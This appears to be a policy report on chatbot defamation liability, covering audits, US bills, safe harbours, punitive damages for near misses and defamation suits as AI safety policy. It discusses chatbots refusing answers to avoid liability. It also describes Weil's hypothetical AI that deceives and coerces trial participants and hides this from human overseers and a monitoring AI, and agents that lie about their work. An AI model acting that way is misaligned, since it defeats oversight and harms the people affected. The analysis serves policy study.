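An auditor asks two systems the same 1,000 questions about randomly chosen people. System A answers 900 and makes 45 false accusations, an error rate of 5%. System B answers 300 and makes 6, a rate of 2%. If the limit is 3%, only B qualifies. The auditor then checks A's 300 most confident answers and finds 3 false accusations, a rate of 1%. A makes half as many false accusations as B when both answer 300 questions, so B qualified only because it answered fewer questions.

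A fair audit would therefore compare error rates at equal answer rates. The developer would have to give the auditor a confidence level for each answer, along with the answers its filters had blocked. The auditor should also separate questions about people with well-documented records from questions about people for whom no reliable source exists. A refusal withholds a true answer in the first case, but "I don't know" is correct in the second and shouldn't lose credit.

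Developers could try to game the audit by training on its questions, giving the auditor a more careful version than the public gets, or looking for a lenient auditor. The auditor should test the public product with new, secret questions each time, and the developer shouldn't choose the auditor. The sample also has to be large. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, showing a false accusation rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without a false accusation.

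Dickinson's case against special legislation applies most strongly here. Early elevator laws specified rope strength and brakes, and Minnesota required licensed attendants in cities of more than 50,000 people. Such detailed rules go out of date, and he expects large technology companies to shape the ones written for AI. An error limit should last longer than a list of techniques, but a limit set for today's models would soon be too easy to meet. Lawmakers could tie the limit to the best systems' results in the latest audit. They would also have to keep the audit affordable, or it would protect established companies from new competitors.

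A safe harbour also leaves victims without compensation for the harm that remains after retraining, which is $28m in the example of the firm. If the firm had to pay more than $2.5m towards that harm, refusing would again be cheaper than retraining. One solution is to compensate victims from a fund paid for by a fixed charge on all chatbot companies, however many errors they make, so that no company could save money by having its chatbot refuse to answer.

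In the United States, a safe harbour would probably be easier to defend in court than a penalty for refusing, because it doesn't order anyone to speak. Volokh argues that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as The New York Times, and a law that ordered a chatbot to discuss people's criminal records would face an obvious challenge. Lawmakers should also stop claimants from using a developer's audit as evidence of guilty knowledge, or developers will avoid audits. Henderson and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing Section 230, that a good-faith effort to remove false speech shouldn't make a developer liable if it wouldn't otherwise be.

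### Bills before American legislatures

The U.S. federal bill most relevant to defamation is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), introduced in the Senate by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over reputational injury. A claimant who alleges a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the risk, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. In some circumstances a court could infer a defect without proof of a specific one, which might help claimants who can't show what went wrong inside a model. Terms of service that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. The bill contains no safe harbour for developers who comply with safety regulations, though courts could take compliance into account.

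It also includes strict liability for products in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", even if the developer took all possible care. The effect would depend on how courts read this phrase. If any false accusation were enough to prove a defect, the invented firm would refuse to answer. If claimants also had to identify a better design, the firm would have some reason to improve the model.

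The bill may not fit defamation well. Its findings describe rules that avoid "implicating expressive speech", yet a defamation claim is entirely about speech. Its list of who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general but not companies, so a business like LTL LED might be unable to use it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg adds in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) that it may be hard to identify a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that keeps learning. The firm advises developers to record the designs they considered and why they rejected them. Such records would help a court, but a developer may find it cheaper to write a persuasive file than to build a better model. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session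 ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, whom Google's Gemma model had linked to an invented rape story, released a draft bill of her own in March 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026), the bill would require chatbot developers to use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would end Section 230 two years after enactment. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, from her office, also describes a duty to protect users. But the person a chatbot defames is usually someone other than the user, so unless courts read the duty broadly, it wouldn't have covered the false story about Blackburn herself.

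A New York proposal has the same limit. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) summarizes it as imposing liability when a chatbot gives a user misleading or incorrect information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Clyde Vanel, who sponsored the 2024 bill on warnings, also sponsored a parallel measure, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025). He has moved from requiring a notice to making companies pay for errors, which gives them a better reason to be accurate. The Senate version was in committee in January 2026.

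Other bills would reward refusal however good a chatbot's answers were. One before the Minnesota Legislature would bar operators from letting a chatbot give any substantive response that a person would need a licence to give. New York's S7263 is similar and would let injured people sue, according to AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* (2026). An operator whose chatbot gave flawless legal advice would break such a rule, but could comply by having it refuse every legal question. These bills don't concern defamation, but applying the same rule to questions about people's crimes would produce the refusals that liability without fault produces in the example.

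Several states have also proposed extending defamation law to AI-generated media. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a California bill aimed at people who use digital replicas to impersonate others, which wouldn't cover a model's own mistakes. The law firm Wiley's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk* (2026) describes a more useful idea in a Virginia bill, which would let defendants reduce their damages by apologizing before a lawsuit begins. A similar rule for chatbot developers that admit and correct an error would weaken the incentive *Keene* gives them to admit nothing.

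### Getting one false statement corrected quickly

Suppose a nurse learns on Monday that a chatbot describes her as a convicted thief, and she has a job interview on Friday. If a warning is a complete defence, she has no claim, because the chatbot already carried one. Liability without fault would let her claim money, which may take years, but the threat of a claim would probably make the developer block her name at once. A negligence case would be at least as slow, because her experts would have to find and test a better design. A duty to act after notice is the only one of the five rules meant for her situation.

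A safe harbour based on average accuracy could leave a falsely accused person worse off. A developer whose model is very accurate on average might owe her nothing, even if the model repeated the same false statement in every answer about her. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting a developer only while it acts on complaints. For example, it might have to stop a plainly unsupported accusation within three days, tell the complainant what it had changed, and replace any block on her name with a narrower correction within 90 days.

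This combination costs the invented firm $0.2m for the temporary blocks and $5.5m for retraining and the audit, plus the cost of the narrower corrections to its answers about the 200 complainants. Blocking the complainants and refusing questions about everyone else would cost $8.2m. The firm would therefore choose to retrain if the corrections cost less than $2.5m, or $12,500 per complainant.

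## Defamation suits as a tool of AI safety policy

Some legal scholars want liability to compensate people for damaged reputations and also to make AI companies careful about catastrophes, including those that could follow if a capable AI system deceived the people in charge of it. A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction is usually filling a gap in its knowledge, but a more capable system might produce a falsehood because doing so helps it complete a task or pass an inspection. The training experiments described earlier don't show that fixing the first problem also fixes the second, so the case for defamation suits as a safety tool rests mainly on incentives and institutions.

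### Making developers pay for risk

The law professor Gabriel Weil makes the broadest case for liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Developers profit from powerful systems while other people bear much of the risk, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. A tax suits carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from each ton, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil argues that liability works better for AI because people can often trace an injury to a particular system, while nobody can say how much risk a laboratory's latest decision adds.

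Liability also means regulators don't have to specify how developers should prevent harm. An agency that writes safety rules needs to know which precautions work, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for precautions that no agency has thought of. Weil thinks only strict liability gives developers that reason, because a negligence rule requires only established good practice.

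Under strict liability for defamation, as the previous section explained, a developer that pays for every false answer and earns little from true ones may do best to refuse, which deprives users of true information. Weil replies to a similar objection that governments should reward the benefits of AI directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing companies from paying for harm. But a subsidy that paid a developer for each correct answer about a dishonest builder would be unusual. His argument works better for catastrophic risks, because the public often gains when a developer delays a dangerous system until the system can be made safe.

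### Punitive damages for near misses

The threat of damages can't fully deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave no working courts. Weil therefore proposes making the company pay for that risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

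Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

punitive award = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, and *C*ₚ / *C*ₜ is this claimant's share of the harm that the company can pay for. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If halving the expected injury also halves the risk, *E*ₚ is 1, and if it reduces the risk by only 10%, *E*ₚ is 0.2. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all injuries.

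The last fraction determines how much a defamation claim would be worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *N* is $2 billion and that the same system injured trial participants and defamed other people, doing half of the compensable harm to each group. If *E*ₚ is 0.9 for the participants and 0.1 for the people defamed, the average is 0.5, so the participants would share $1.8 billion and the others $200 million. For most of the defamation cases in this report, even 0.1 seems too high, because a name block or a source check would have prevented the injury without making any catastrophe less likely. A claim should be worth more if the system found a page clearing a man of a crime and still called him a convict because the user wanted an exposé.

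A company couldn't reduce its punitive damages by making small harms rarer, because the remaining claimants would divide the same $2 billion. But it would pay none if it eliminated those harms. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes a potential Goodhart problem, because companies could eliminate the warning signs and do little to prevent the catastrophe.

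American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. They also dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual harm, and in the clinical trial the multiple is 200. There is no precedent for basing an award on a disaster that didn't happen, so Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than court decisions.

The jury would have to estimate the chance of that disaster. If it put the chance at 2% instead of 0.2%, damages would rise from $2 billion to $20 billion. Weil answers that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. That advantage is limited, because his formula uses the risk a reasonable developer would have estimated before the failure. He suggests using tests of a model's tendency to deceive as evidence, which would give companies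 and claimants a reason to improve those tests.

### A standard for false statements

A year before ChatGPT appeared, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard would therefore become stricter as the technology improved. Nobody would have to show damage, find a victim or prove intent, so an invented nursing qualification would violate the standard just as an invented criminal conviction would.

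Evans and colleagues deliberately chose truthfulness over honesty as their standard. An assessor can compare a statement with the world, whereas testing honesty requires knowing what the system internally represents as true. They also worried that if training rewards a useful falsehood, a system might come to represent it as true and then pass an honesty test. Their standard treats an ignorant mistake and a deception the same. The difference hardly matters to the person defamed, but it is what a safety researcher most needs to know. They thought later standards might also measure honesty.

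They describe two kinds of institution to apply the standard. Certifiers would test a system before release, which requires extensive access and some guarantee that the public gets the same system. Adjudicators would rule on individual challenged statements, using records of what the system produced and in what context. Other organisations could try to get released systems to state falsehoods and publish the results. Applying the standard should be easier for AI than for people, because recording everything a person says would take constant surveillance, and few people would mind if chatbots were barred from telling white lies.

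A body with the power to declare statements false can enforce its own mistakes. Evans and colleagues mention a public health agency that wanted an AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. The agency was right, but would have had trouble proving it to an adjudicator. Politicians could also appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would then guide later rulings and perhaps the AI systems that help make them. As safeguards, the paper suggests that adjudicators should rely more on evidence than on precedent, and that an AI system should be free to state a disputed view if it adds that the adjudicator would probably disagree. Several bodies would make it harder for one group to control what counts as true, but would also give political groups more bodies to try to capture.

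Several pieces of this plan exist in 2026, whether or not the paper inspired them. Artificial Analysis tests released models for factual errors, and the MASK benchmark tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Courts in Munich and Illinois have begun to judge AI statements, though only those that damage someone's reputation. A Michigan bill comes closer to the original idea. According to *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, the bill targets, among other things, chatbots for minors that can put validating a user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. The state's attorney general could impose a penalty even if no child was harmed.

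Evans and colleagues expected truthfulness rules to work best while only a few developers controlled the capable systems. The plan is now harder to carry out because people have downloaded Google's Gemma models hundreds of millions of times, and no certifier can check that each copy still behaves like the one it tested.

### What defamation suits could contribute

A developer that expects to have to show in court that it was careful needs figures on how often its model is wrong, and staff who can reproduce a reported error and find its cause. Those staff could also investigate falsehoods that nobody sues over. For their work to matter to safety, the company would have to let them test whatever they liked and delay a release, which no defamation ruling so far requires.

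For AI safety, the records from a defamation suit could be more valuable than the damages. The most useful records would show whether the system had the correct information when it produced the falsehood. To test this, an expert would need the pages the system retrieved, the exact version of the model and its answers to neutral questions about the same fact. The expert could then distinguish a confusion between two people from a statement that contradicts the system's own evidence. A defamation claimant has little reason to request this material, since the case depends on what people at the company knew and did. Judges could encourage such requests by treating these tests as relevant to whether the developer took reasonable care.

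Lawsuits also give insurers data. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. In principle, an insurer could use such data to demand tests before covering a developer, and charge more if the results were poor. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, examines when this reduces harm despite moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay. He thinks insurance has little potential to reduce frequent, small harms, which customers and ordinary liability already discourage somewhat, but much more to reduce catastrophes. Defamation belongs mostly to the first group. He also cites critics who found insurers encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information.

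Insurers may not take on the job anyway. In late 2025, Trout thought existing policies probably covered most losses from hallucinations. But a standard clause, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), now lets insurers remove coverage for "personal and advertising injury" caused by generative AI from general business policies. That coverage traditionally includes defamation, according to Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap*. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use such clauses, though nobody knows yet how many will adopt them.

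A developer without insurance pays for its own errors, which gives it more reason to avoid them, but no insurer will inspect its model. A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expects that some insurers may instead cover AI risks for an extra premium, and those insurers would need to measure the risks. Such coverage would still depend on the courts, because a company that owes nothing for its falsehoods has no reason to insure against them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability.

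### What they miss

Some deception has no identifiable victim. If an AI system spreads false stories about voting machines, millions of people may be slightly worse informed, but none of them has a claim worth bringing. Weil accepts that tort law can't deal with political disinformation and leaves it to other policies.

In other cases, the victims never find out that they were deceived. If the drug in Weil's example had been harmless, the participants would probably not have sued, and people might never have learned that the system deceived its overseers, even though it would have been just as dangerous. This is also why Evans and colleagues preferred to judge statements by their truth rather than by the harm they cause.

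The largest losses exceed what any company can pay. Trout estimates that one company can get at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance. In 2025 he thought a bill that size would probably bankrupt the smaller AI companies, though not Google or Meta. Anthropic has grown a great deal since then, but in its filing for a stock market listing it still warns that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance didn't fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Under a proposal published by Lawfare, the leading AI companies would share any liability left over, which would give each a reason to watch the others. Defamation damages are tiny by comparison, so companies learn nothing from them about handling losses on this scale.

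### Practice or distraction

The best case for defamation suits is that they give courts and companies practice at investigating deceptive AI systems before a disaster. Suits over ordinary falsehoods let judges practise weighing expert evidence about models while the stakes are low, and they give companies a reason to keep records and measure errors. Early rules also tend to last. Evans and colleagues thought the first standards for AI truthfulness could persist for decades. If courts decide now that a general warning excuses a false summary, a company may later rely on the same excuse when its AI agent lies about the work it has done. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) similarly rejects the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's view that it is too early to rely on existing tort law for AI.

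The best case against defamation suits is that they could make deception worse. A company will deal with a lawyer's complaint before a suspicion that its model hides information from testers, because only the complaint comes with a deadline. It may train the model to deny people's convictions even when it has a record of them, or stop measuring the model's uncertainty because a claimant could use the figures. Either would leave the company knowing less about whether its model is honest. Since accuracy and honesty can diverge, as in the MASK results, a company could win every defamation case and still release a system that deceives its users.

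The second argument is stronger under current law, because a developer can usually satisfy a complainant by blocking their name, and maintaining a list of blocked names doesn't prepare anyone to detect deception. The first argument would become stronger if courts gave developers credit for auditing model output about randomly chosen people and for checking a model's reports about its own actions, because those methods would carry over directly to more capable systems.

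### Other levers in late 2026

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the inquiry came amid scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not disclosed. In October the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi reported in *Scoop* (2026). Curi's unnamed source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), said that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the FTC plans to make executives testify.

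Of these items, the marketing materials are the most relevant to whether a model is honest, though none concerns it directly. The FTC could compare what a company tells customers about reliability with its internal error rates. That would test the company's honesty more than the model's, but a company that had to justify its claims would need to measure how often its model is wrong. The FTC also doesn't need to find a person whose reputation suffered.

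Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the White House accord of 29 September commits six companies to voluntary safety practices. These include independent audits and protection against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December to "monitor model safety", with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An audit of controls checks whether a company follows its procedures, which it can do perfectly while its model misleads people. Whether these auditors will examine honesty depends on what the standards require. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering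 making the commitments binding.

Two state-level proposals deal only with disasters. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models, much as Weil recommends. An Illinois bill would instead protect developers from liability for events such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, whatever their model's error rate, if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supports the Illinois bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

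| Lever | What sets it off | What it examines | Does it test whether a model is honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation suit | Damage to a reputation | One false statement and the company's care | Only if an expert compares the statement with the model's own evidence |
| FTC inquiry | The agency's own decision | Incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Not directly; it could test the company's claims |
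| White House accord | A fixed timetable | Internal controls and "model safety" | Unknown until the standards appear |
| Model bill on catastrophic harm | A catastrophe | Who caused the harm | No |
| Illinois bill | A catastrophe | The developer's conduct and published reports | No |
| Michigan bill | Harm to a child, or action by the attorney general | What a chatbot for minors is capable of, including flattery over accuracy | Partly |

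The audits could fill this gap most easily, because auditors don't have to wait for a victim and could ask for a company's logs. They could give AI agents impossible tasks, as researchers did in the experiment described earlier, and check the agents' reports against those logs.
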